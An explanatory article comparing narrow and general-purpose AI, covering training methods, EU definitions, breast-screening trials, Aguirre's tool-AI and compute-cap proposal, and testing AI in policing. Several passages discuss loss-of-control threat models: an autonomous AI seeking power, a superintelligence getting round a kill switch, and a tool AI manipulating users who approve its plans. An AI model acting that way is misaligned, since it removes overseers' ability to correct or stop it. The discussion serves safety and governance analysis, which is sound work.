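# Narrow versus general AI: can limiting what AI systems do build trust and reduce risk?

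## What "narrow" and "general" mean for an AI system

A narrow AI system, also called task-specific AI, performs one defined task or a small set of related tasks. Examples include chess engines and programs that score breast scans for signs of cancer. A general-purpose AI system handles a wide range of tasks, most of which its developers didn't specifically build it for. The same chatbot can translate a letter, correct a computer program and comment on a scan. Most AI in practical use was narrow until the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. General-purpose systems have since spread through offices, schools and public services, and people disagree about whether that is wise.

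Some researchers, campaigners and public bodies want to keep AI narrow wherever possible. Some fear that people could lose control of systems that are both broad and powerful. Others argue that a public service can test a tool with one job more thoroughly than a tool with thousands. Opponents answer that general systems work better, that people want them, or that the law should regulate how people use AI, not how broad it is. Part of the disagreement arises because "narrow" can describe how engineers trained a system, what its interface lets users do, or what a licence permits.

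### How developers build each kind

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) identifies training as the clearest technical difference. Developers of a task-specific system define the task through labelled examples, which pair inputs with correct answers. For breast screening, the input is an image and the label records whether the woman turned out to have cancer. The model produces an answer, and a training algorithm compares it with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error. This process repeats across the training examples. Developers hold back other labelled examples to test the model afterwards. Because the test uses the same task as the training, the accuracy figure is easy to interpret, and another team with the same data can check it.

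Developers of a general-purpose model start without any such task. They use self-supervision, in which the labels come from the data itself. An algorithm hides a word in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the words that might fill the gap, and the hidden word is the right answer. Because nobody has to label anything, the training text can include a large part of the internet. To predict well, the model has to form an internal representation of how words relate to one another. Wang and colleagues attribute its breadth to that representation, which also works for tasks that nobody trained the model on.

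This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned survey of the science (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then train the model further. They may show it examples of good answers, or reward outputs that people prefer or solutions that a computer can verify, such as correct mathematics. They then add an interface, filters and connections to other software to make an AI system, of which the model is one component. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other parts.

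The AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, defines general-purpose models by what they can do. Article 3(63) covers any model that shows "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. Training by self-supervision on large amounts of data is typical but not required. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, but it exempts models still in research or prototyping. Under Recital 97, the rules for general-purpose models continue to apply when such a model forms part of a system.

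"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 that use a numerical threshold. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises them, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Models that only transcribe speech, sharpen images, forecast weather or play games don't count, even above that threshold. The concept is less developed outside the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found eight legal or policy definitions of "general-purpose AI" and 27 of "generative AI". The scope of Singapore's framework depends only on the type of output, so it covers a small text-writing tool but not a broad model that generates no content.

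### Scope, capability and autonomy

Scope is the range of tasks that a system can do or is allowed to do. It varies separately from capability, which is how well the system does those tasks, and from autonomy, which is how far it plans and acts without a person approving the steps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind framework that grades each of the three on its own scale. The physicist Anthony Aguirre bases a safety argument on a diagram of much the same three properties.

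A program that predicts protein structure is narrow and highly capable but has almost no autonomy. It takes in a sequence of amino acids, returns a three-dimensional shape and stops. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives examples of other combinations. It scores four well-known systems from 0 to 5 on several properties, three of which appear below. In the paper, "efficacy" means how much a system can change its surroundings.

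| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools (an agent) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The self-driving car has the most autonomy and the most power to do physical harm, but it can only drive. The chatbot has a wide scope but acts only when someone types. A similar model that can use a web browser and operate other software is an agent, with the same breadth and more autonomy. AlphaGo has the same autonomy score as the agent because it chooses its own moves, but those moves can affect only a Go board. These profiles date from early 2025, and developers have since replaced the models they describe. Autonomy especially has risen, because companies now deploy agents far more widely and let them do more unsupervised.

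Researchers can disagree about whether a given system is narrow or general. The DeepMind framework lists protein-structure prediction as a narrow task. But Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, or design new peptides. These uses can count as one task or many, depending on how finely one divides the work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree, from mastery of a single game up to the full range of human cognitive work.

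### Four ways to be narrow

Suppose a hospital wants help with reading breast scans. It could arrive at a narrow system by four different routes.

It could buy software trained only for that task. Transpara, a commercial product, examines a set of mammograms and returns a risk score from 1 to 10. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of it on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations with known outcomes. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. It did no better than the older version on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, and gave the top score to about 45% of them.

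Stronger evidence for this route comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted scans by risk to decide whether one or two radiologists would read them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, with the same rate of false alarms. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial showed that AI support was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial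 tested radiologists working with narrow software, so it did not measure how the software would perform alone.

The hospital could also take a general model and cut it down. *MammoWise* (2026) describes one such attempt with MedGemma, a medical model that Google derived from its general Gemma model. The developers froze MedGemma's weights, added small components and trained only those, on 2,200 images. This method adds a skill but removes very little of what the model can already do. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested how much general ability a larger version of MedGemma had lost through medical training. It averaged 64.9% on three general tests, against roughly 66.8% for the Gemma model it was built on. A heavier medical training recipe reduced the same Gemma model's score by 6.5 points. Even after these losses, the models can do far more than medicine, and Wang and colleagues still class a fine-tuned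 general model as general-purpose. Developers can also cut models down in other ways, such as distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the outputs of a larger one.

A third option is to leave a general model unchanged and restrict it with a wrapper, meaning the interface, instructions and filters that present it as a single-purpose product. Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, tested the simplest kind. They told four commercial chat models to act as specialist breast radiologists, gave them a short guide to the standard scoring system, and showed them scans from 179 women. On standard mammograms, the models were right about whether to biopsy in 61% to 75% of cases, compared with 85% to 90% for three radiologists.

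In those figures, the "right" call came from two other radiologists' reading of the images, so the human readers' scores partly measured agreement with colleagues. When Ardakani and colleagues asked for a probability of cancer and checked it against tissue samples or long-term follow-up, the two best models performed about as well as the radiologists, but only after someone had outlined the suspicious area for them. The models date from early 2026, and the comparison included no specialised software. This is a weak basis for choosing between narrow and general AI, but it does show that telling a model to be a radiologist is not enough to give it a radiologist's skills.

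Fencing in a system can also mean limiting its access. The hospital might let the model see the scan but not the rest of the patient's record, and not let it book a biopsy. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its job. Least privilege is the first of ten principles for managing AI agents in the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of safety research priorities from Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

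Finally, a law or a contract can restrict how a system is used without changing its abilities. The newest version of Transpara has US Food and Drug Administration clearance and a European CE mark for two- and three-dimensional mammography, and a hospital that used it for something else would be outside those approvals. A contract could likewise allow staff to use a general chatbot only for breast scans, but the chatbot would still answer questions about tax law. The restriction applies to the staff, so how well it works depends on how closely they follow it and how well managers enforce it.

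An argument for narrow AI often holds for one of these routes and fails for another. Software that can only return a number from 1 to 10 cannot help anyone write a fraudulent email. A fine-tuned general model might, and a general model under a restrictive contract certainly could unless other safeguards stopped it. The routes differ less in how they can be tested. Ardakani and colleagues could check a wrapped chatbot against known outcomes much as Larsen and colleagues checked Transpara, though the chatbot result applies to the hospital's real use only if the wrapper keeps users to the tested task.

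### Where things stand, and a dispute about the word

In late 2026, general-purpose models lead in most language, coding and reasoning work because of training and demand. Specialised systems persist in driving, medical imaging and structural biology. Several Swedish regions, for example, have begun to use AI-supported breast screening of the kind tested in MASAI. But developers in these fields are also borrowing methods from general AI. *Mammo-FM* (2025) presents a single model pre-trained on large numbers of breast images and their accompanying reports to handle diagnosis, prognosis and report writing. The paper argues that building a separate model for each task wastes effort and that such models often generalise worse, because each has less data to learn from. Mammo-FM is still narrow by wider standards, since all of its tasks are within breast imaging.

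Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, rejects the term "general-purpose" as a "greatly misleading marketing term" and classes large language models as narrow. Rehak argues that a chatbot responds to every prompt, but that the answer is often useless and it takes knowledge of the subject to tell. Much of the evidence for this comes from older models and is out of date now that general models lead in coding and reasoning, but attempting a task is still different from doing it well. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a related point that a general model used by a police force will attempt any task an officer can put into words. The European definition requires a model to perform its many tasks "competently", not just attempt them.

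*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a more theoretical objection. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result showing that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem counts against a claim of unlimited generality, but it is only a weak objection to the modest sense of "general" used here, in which a model handles a wide range of the tasks that people actually set and need not be the best at any of them.

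Advocates of narrow AI claim that it reduces risk and that it builds trust, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. They argue that limited scope reduces risk because a system that can do less offers fewer openings for misuse and fewer ways to fail unexpectedly. On trust, *Just aware enough* (2026) gives a reason to expect a benefit: systems for a specific domain are easier to explain, monitor and regulate, since their range and standards of performance are limited. But that does not guarantee that anyone will explain these systems or that the public will listen. Trust is also useful only when it is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task. Patients could, for example, trust a fluent chatbot that reads scans badly and distrust a specialised program that helps their radiologist find more cancers.

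## The case for tool AI as protection against losing control

Some people want to limit AI because they fear that humans could permanently lose control of it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants them to build tool AI instead, meaning systems that stay under human control because they lack at least one of those properties. A narrow system meets that condition, but so does a general one with limited autonomy or intelligence.

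### Why the combination is dangerous

Aguirre begins by arguing that narrow systems are more predictable. A chess program may make a move that no human would have foreseen, but it won't do anything except play chess. A general system's abilities are much harder to foresee. GPT-4, for example, acquired many that its developers hadn't planned.

This matters less if the system only answers questions and a person decides what to do with the answers. Aguirre argues that an autonomous system would have reason to acquire power, since power helps with almost any goal. A weak system that tried this would fail, but one that outperformed human experts at most intellectual work might succeed, and it could also design better versions of itself.

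Aguirre illustrates why people could not supervise such a system by asking readers to imagine running a company whose employees all work a hundred times faster than the chief executive. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many independent settings as the system has ways to vary. He concludes that controlling a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is close to mathematically impossible, though he admits that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. Ashby's law gives this conclusion only weak support, because it concerns steering everything a system does, whereas a fuse can cut the power to a machine far more complicated than itself. The argument also depends on a superintelligence anticipating the fuse and getting round it, which is plausible for a system that plans better than its operators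 but doesn't follow from the law.

Aguirre grants that autonomous general AI at the level of human experts might be manageable, since societies already manage large numbers of clever people. But he worries that it wouldn't stay at that level, because companies and countries would compete to improve it and the systems would do much of that work themselves.

Systems with only one of the three properties worry him least. AlphaGo is highly capable but can only play Go. An auction-bidding bot acts alone but is neither broad nor clever. A small language model will discuss anything, but not very well and only when someone asks. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need much more care. His proposed rules grade systems accordingly:

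| Properties that are strong | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove and other safeguards |
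| Any system above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The table is more permissive than Aguirre's slogan about closing the gates to such AI, because a developer could build a system that is strong in all three properties if it stayed under the caps and came with the required guarantee. But Aguirre says nobody can yet give that guarantee for such a system, so in practice the fourth row would also be a ban for now.

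In March 2025, Aguirre thought that only humans combined all three properties. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily set it up to carry out long tasks without supervision. By that test, the most capable general-purpose agents now on sale probably belong in the fourth row. He designed the rules to prevent certain systems from being built, but applying them today would mean licensing or withdrawing products that people already use.

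### Limits on computing power

All powerful general models require enormous amounts of computation, and Aguirre proposes to control them by limiting it. He would cap training at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and running a system at 10²⁰ operations per second. He estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, one-fiftieth of the training cap. As of March 2025, no company had reached that cap.

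By Aguirre's figures, the cap on running speed falls about where a reasoning model of early 2025 would match human speed on hard problems. OpenAI's o3, which works through long chains of reasoning before it answers, would have needed about 10²⁰ operations per second to solve a set of abstract puzzles as quickly as competent humans. The cap is therefore tighter than it would seem from a model like GPT-4, which needs only roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to process text as fast as a person does.

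If a developer distils a large model into a small one, the caps would also count the computation that trained the large model towards the small model's total. Fine-tuning would add to the total in the same way. A hospital's cut-down version of a giant general model would therefore count as giant, even if it did only a modest job. Narrow systems trained from scratch would fall well below the caps; AlphaFold, for example, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation.

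Aguirre would enforce the caps through hardware, because chips are much easier to police than software. Anyone can copy a program, but a single firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Chip makers could build in controls similar to those that already disable stolen phones. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a signed permit from an overseer. It could also confirm its rough location by answering signed messages from a known station. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

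In Aguirre's example, enforcement starts in the United States. The government asks companies to halt any training run that might exceed the cap, and within about a year it requires them to register every run above 10²⁵ operations. It then negotiates with China and other countries that make advanced chips to set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that did not join.

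This plan depends on the United States and China each deciding, for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from developing technology they strongly want. Someone would also have to hold the permits. By default it would be the company that sold the chips, although he suggests that several parties could share the role. He acknowledges that at the national level the arrangement looks a lot like nationalising computing power, and that people would object over privacy and surveillance.

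The caps would also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at the same rate, a capability that took 10²⁷ operations would take about 10²⁵ five years later (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). Regulators could lower the caps, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips. Aguirre accepts this and defends the caps as a way to gain time.

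### Liability and numerical guarantees

Computing power is only a rough guide to capability, and it doesn't show whether a system is narrow or acts alone. Aguirre would use liability law to encourage developers to leave out one of the three properties. Developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could seek full damages from any of the companies involved, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and in the worst cases criminally liable.

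A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, that it used less than a tenth of the capped computing power, or that it was safe and controllable. A self-driving car would qualify as narrow, though existing vehicle regulation would still apply. A capable but limited personal assistant would qualify as weak.

The definitions are strict. A system counts as narrow only if its developer specifically designed and trained it for a fixed and limited set of tasks. A breast-screening product built on a general model would fail that test. A system counts as passive only if it remains largely unable to act alone even after modest modification. Many chatbots would fail, since developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding outside software.

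The threat of liability could change what companies build before anyone is hurt. But a court could not compensate people for a permanent loss of control over AI, and a company that expected to win an enormous market might accept the legal risk. Aguirre agrees that liability should not be the main way to prevent large-scale harm. He includes it because legislators could clarify the law faster than they could create a licensing system. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force.

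Aguirre wants numerical guarantees for systems that have some autonomy. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human website, he defines a guarantee as the probability of some event, with a reason to believe the figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such numbers, including the average time between failures. He hopes AI developers can go further by using formal verification to prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as always allowing a human to shut it down.

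Engineers can do this today for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre expects AI to help extend the method to more complex software, perhaps including AI systems themselves, but calls this a very ambitious programme. Even then, a proof would cover only the properties that engineers could specify. It is much easier to state precisely that an off switch must work than that a system must not manipulate the person deciding whether to use the switch.

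### What people would give up by waiting

Aguirre argues that tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI. AI can speed up medicine by giving biologists, chemists and doctors better instruments, without replacing them. Many of the best systems for recognising speech, modelling proteins or playing games are narrow and use little computation. Developers could also combine breadth with specialisation by spending half of a computing budget on general training and half on a small range of tasks. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody trained a larger one.

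Webb's estimate is an opinion, and the other examples show only that tools can achieve a lot, not that they can achieve nearly everything. Aguirre himself mentions the difficult case of driving, which looks like a narrow task but requires extensive knowledge of the world to handle rare situations safely. Other apparently narrow jobs may need similarly broad knowledge.

He also argues for waiting even if superintelligence does offer something that tools cannot. Almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits if people wait until they can build it safely, but they could lose everything if they rush. In the same chapter, he accepts that waiting would delay cures for many diseases, which he calls "a real cost".

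Let *p* be the chance of an irreversible disaster if people build the system now, and *q* the chance if they wait. Let *V* be the value that a disaster would destroy, and *C* the value lost by waiting. Waiting is better when (*p* − *q*) × *V* is greater than *C*. If *V* includes the whole human future, even a small reduction in risk can justify a long delay.

Waiting reduces the risk if researchers use the time to learn how to control these systems, or if governments use it to build institutions that can. But if a less careful rival builds the system anyway, *p* and *q* may be almost equal, and those who waited will have lost *C* for nothing. The argument for waiting therefore depends on the enforcement plan. Aguirre argues that neither the United States nor China could control a superintelligence, so the winner of a race between them would gain nothing worth having. That argument will persuade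 only governments that already believe they could not control one.

*C* also falls unevenly. People who are seriously ill now would bear much of it, and some would die before the benefits arrived. "Almost everyone" is a fair description if the delay lasts a few years, but much less so if it lasts for generations.

### Earlier proposals and what they limit

The idea of keeping advanced AI as a tool predates today's general-purpose models. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group that hoped to make powerful AI safe by giving it carefully designed goals. He thought the group had overlooked a simpler option, which was to build AI that works like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it (excerpt reposted as *Holden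 Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*).

In Karnofsky's account, agents and tools both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought that programmers could usually separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. His proposal removed only the system's ability to act, so a tool could still be as general and intelligent as anyone liked.

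Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the group that Karnofsky had criticised, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, which no human can follow. If designers reward the system for plans that users understand and approve, they also reward it for influencing those users. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies, with great confidence, that the patient will soon die. The patient then commits suicide, which by the system's measure gets rid of the disease at no cost.

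This objection is strongest when nobody can test a plan before relying on it. Yudkowsky also gave the example of a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a cancer-curing protein. Human approval is a strong safeguard in that case, because a laboratory can make the protein and see what it does without following the system's reasoning. Nobody can test a plan for running an economy or fighting a war this way, so human approval is a weak safeguard there.

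Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People leave these decisions to machines because approving each one would be more trouble than it was worth. A later forum post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, treats Karnofsky's view as a testable forecast, and the record so far is mixed. The first popular general-purpose systems were tools, which answered questions and left people to act. But Aguirre attributes this largely to the systems' incompetence at complex tasks. As they improved, companies began turning them into agents, much as Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues they would.

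In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler restricts an AI system's task but leaves its knowledge broad. He imagines advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded job with bounded resources in a bounded time. His main example is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then it would stop. The collection as a whole could do anything, because one of its services would be developing new services.

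Dividing the work in this way gives engineers more chances to check it. They can test each component separately, control what information it receives, reset it between jobs and have independently built systems criticise its output. Drexler argues that a single self-improving agent would offer no compelling practical advantage over a collection of separate services. He still expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it, partly because so many people want to and the services themselves would make it easier. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also warns that the services could help criminals and produce addictive products that please the people they harm.

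The most detailed recent design comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the ways a system can affect the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals of its own and very few affordances. One part would generate possible explanations of the available data and judge how likely each one was. The other would use those explanations to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

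The restriction on output is central to Scientist AI's design. A chatbot can choose among many replies, and some might serve a hidden aim. Scientist AI would have only one correct probability for each question, given its explanations, and training would push it towards that number. Its forecasts could still influence events. A confident election forecast, for example, might change how people vote. To prevent this, operators could ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no effect.

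Bengio and colleagues also propose using the system as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it was checking, so this approach needs very powerful general AI. It is still a plan, and a real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities. Much of the paper's research programme is aimed at reducing the resulting errors.

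The proposals therefore differ a good deal in what they would take away:

| Proposal | What it limits | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: tools | Carrying out actions | General intelligence |
| Drexler: services | The task, time and resources of each service | Broad knowledge, and general ability across the whole collection |
| Bengio and colleagues: Scientist AI | Goals, and most ways of affecting the world | Broad knowledge and high intelligence |
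| Aguirre: tool AI | At least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence | The other two, under increasing oversight |

Only Drexler and Aguirre give narrowness an important role, and Drexler would narrow a system's tasks, not its knowledge. None of these proposals requires a system as narrow as the breast-screening software described earlier.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made part of this case a public demand in its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports developing it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement's introduction contrasts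 superintelligence with AI tools, which it says could improve health and prosperity.

The statement covers much less than Aguirre's programme. It doesn't propose computing caps or liability rules, and it would not restrict autonomous general systems short of superintelligence. That probably helped it attract people who agree on little else. But to turn it into law, legislators would have to decide how to recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it, and who would judge whether scientists had reached agreement.

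### Whether breadth or autonomy is the problem

If autonomy is the only real source of danger, the fear of losing control gives no reason to keep AI narrow. A hospital could then use a very general model safely, as long as it only answered questions. Karnofsky's proposal implies this, and Bengio and colleagues come close to implying it.

Whether an autonomous system could become a threat also depends partly on the breadth of its abilities. A self-driving car makes thousands of decisions without human approval, but nobody expects it to take over a government, because it can only drive. In principle, then, a society could guard against loss of control by restricting either autonomy or breadth.

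In practice, autonomy is easy to add back. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having other software carry out the answers. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at long-term planning or to avoid questions about what to do, but either measure would make them less useful. A system trained for a single task is harder to convert, because someone would have to retrain it to do anything else. This is the best argument for narrowness in the debate about control, but it doesn't apply to a general model behind a restrictive interface.

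Misuse is a separate danger, and removing autonomy does little to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons or election propaganda, and they propose having a second copy of the system screen its answers. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties. Narrowness doesn't fully prevent misuse either. Aguirre would apply stricter rules to an expert system for virology even if it were narrow and passive, because its one subject is dangerous.

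Aguirre thinks tools can be dangerous too. He compares them to a chainsaw, which can do terrible damage but, unlike a pet tiger, has no will of its own. In *Engineering the future*, he asks whether society can manage powerful tools and answers "a clear...maybe". They could help people make chemical weapons, though he thinks improved versions of current safety methods may be enough to prevent this if companies manage the systems and access to them responsibly. He would restrict the public release of powerful models, because users can usually remove the safeguards once they have a copy. He also warns of impersonation and more effective scams, and thinks tools would probably displace many workers even if nobody built anything more advanced. Another of his examples is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. They do a single job with little autonomy, and companies already use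 them to keep people scrolling.

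## The case that narrow systems can be tested, and the case for regulating uses instead

Public bodies can find out how often a narrow AI system goes wrong, which is a more everyday reason to prefer one than the fear of losing control. A police force that buys software to sort child welfare reports needs to know how many urgent ones it will miss, and whether it will miss more from some groups than from others. With a narrow tool, the force can measure both before anyone relies on the results. Some researchers conclude that public services should use narrow tools wherever they can. Others agree that general models are hard to test, but think the law should regulate what people do with them.

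### How a fixed task makes testing possible

Developers can test a narrow system on the same task they trained it for. Wang and colleagues add that evaluators know what range of inputs to cover, because the system accepts only one kind.

Suppose a police force has software that reads a standard form about a child's welfare and marks the case as urgent or routine. (The figures in this example are invented.) The developers kept 1,000 old cases out of training. In 200 of them, the child turned out to need urgent help.

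| | All cases | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Urgent cases | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Urgent cases that the software flagged | 160 | 136 | 24 |
| Share of urgent cases missed | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| Share of routine cases wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 89% | 84% |

The software is right 88% of the time, and its accuracy for the two groups differs by only five percentage points. But it misses 40% of the urgent cases in group B, compared with 15% in group A. Most cases are routine, so much of this gap doesn't show up in the accuracy figures. Group B's miss rate comes from only 40 urgent cases and could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. Even so, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

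Once the force knows about the gap, the developers can try to close it. They could collect more cases from group B, give those cases more weight in training, or constrain the algorithm to bring the two miss rates closer together. They could also change one answer on the form at a time and see how the result changes. This might reveal that the software relies on something irrelevant, such as which station filled in the form. Other forces with the same task can learn from the results.

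A test like this is only as reliable as the records it uses. If social workers overlooked some children who needed help, the software can score well by overlooking the same kind of child. The cases it handles in use may also differ from those in the test. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Narrow policing tools have also caused harm. A fixed task makes good testing possible, but somebody still has to test the tool where people will use it.

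### What changes with a general model

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Sam Relins and Daniel Birks of the University of Leeds argue that general models remove the conditions that made this kind of testing work. They focus on policing, where mistakes can deprive people of their safety or liberty, but expect the same problems in other public services. Developers building a narrow tool have to define the task, inspect the data and decide what counts as an error, so they answer many of a safety review's questions along the way. Giving a general model a new job only requires writing a prompt, so people can skip those questions.

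Suppose the force now asks a general model to read each child's whole file and write a summary. There is no single correct summary to compare it with. Even if every sentence is true, the summary could mislead by leaving out one visit from a social worker. Relins and Birks add that measurement is difficult even for computer code, where it should be easiest. They cite tests by Rein (2025) in which code written by general models was often unfit for use even when it passed the automatic checks.

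Bias also becomes harder to measure. A summary might describe one child as "aggressive" and another as "distressed" for the same behaviour, and this wouldn't appear in any table of error rates. Relins and Birks also cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models that passed standard bias tests still associated race with crime and weapons when tested indirectly.

Relins and Birks go too far in concluding that evaluators can't break down bias in free text by group. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) gave models pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity, and asked graders to compare the answers. It found a bias rate of 26%, with a margin of error from 20% to 31%. A police force could do much the same by changing the ethnicity recorded in a file and comparing the two summaries. But the bias rates in the palliative care study differed significantly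 between graders, so the result depends partly on who grades the answers. The force would also need to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model.

A general model will readily explain its output, but Turpin and colleagues (2023), whom Relins and Birks cite, showed that such explanations often don't reflect what produced the output. If an officer asks why a summary describes a child as high-risk, the model will give a fluent answer that may not be the real reason. Researchers have made some progress in examining models' internal workings, but a force that rents a commercial model over the internet has no access to those workings. It could still change a detail in the file and see whether the summary changes, though a long file contains thousands of details.

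Finally, it becomes less clear who is responsible for a decision. An officer can see that a risk score is one piece of evidence to weigh against others, but a well-written analysis looks like a colleague's finished work. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They infer that an officer can learn little from the quality of the writing about whether an assessment is right, and that good writing may even be a sign that it is wrong. The inference is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. They were about political persuasion, and a police supplier has less reason to train a model to persuade.

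### Why human review may not solve the problem

Official guidance usually addresses these difficulties by requiring a person to check the output. Relins and Birks think this works for narrow tools because the person and the software do different jobs. The software produces a score with a known error rate, and the officer decides whether the score makes sense given everything else they know about the case.

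A summary is meant to replace the officer's own reading, but the officer has to read the file to find out whether the summary has left out something important. The force therefore saves little time unless officers leave the summaries unchecked. For this reason, Relins and Birks call it incoherent to promise both the full time saving and meaningful human oversight.

The argument is convincing for omissions but weaker for other mistakes, because a claim can be much quicker to check than to find. If the summary gives a page number for every statement, an officer can check those statements without reading the rest of the file. The force could also take a random sample of cases, ask experienced officers to write summaries from scratch, and compare them with the model's. This would estimate how often the model leaves things out, with much less work than checking every case. It wouldn't catch the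 omission in any particular child's summary, but the held-out test of the narrow tool had the same limitation.

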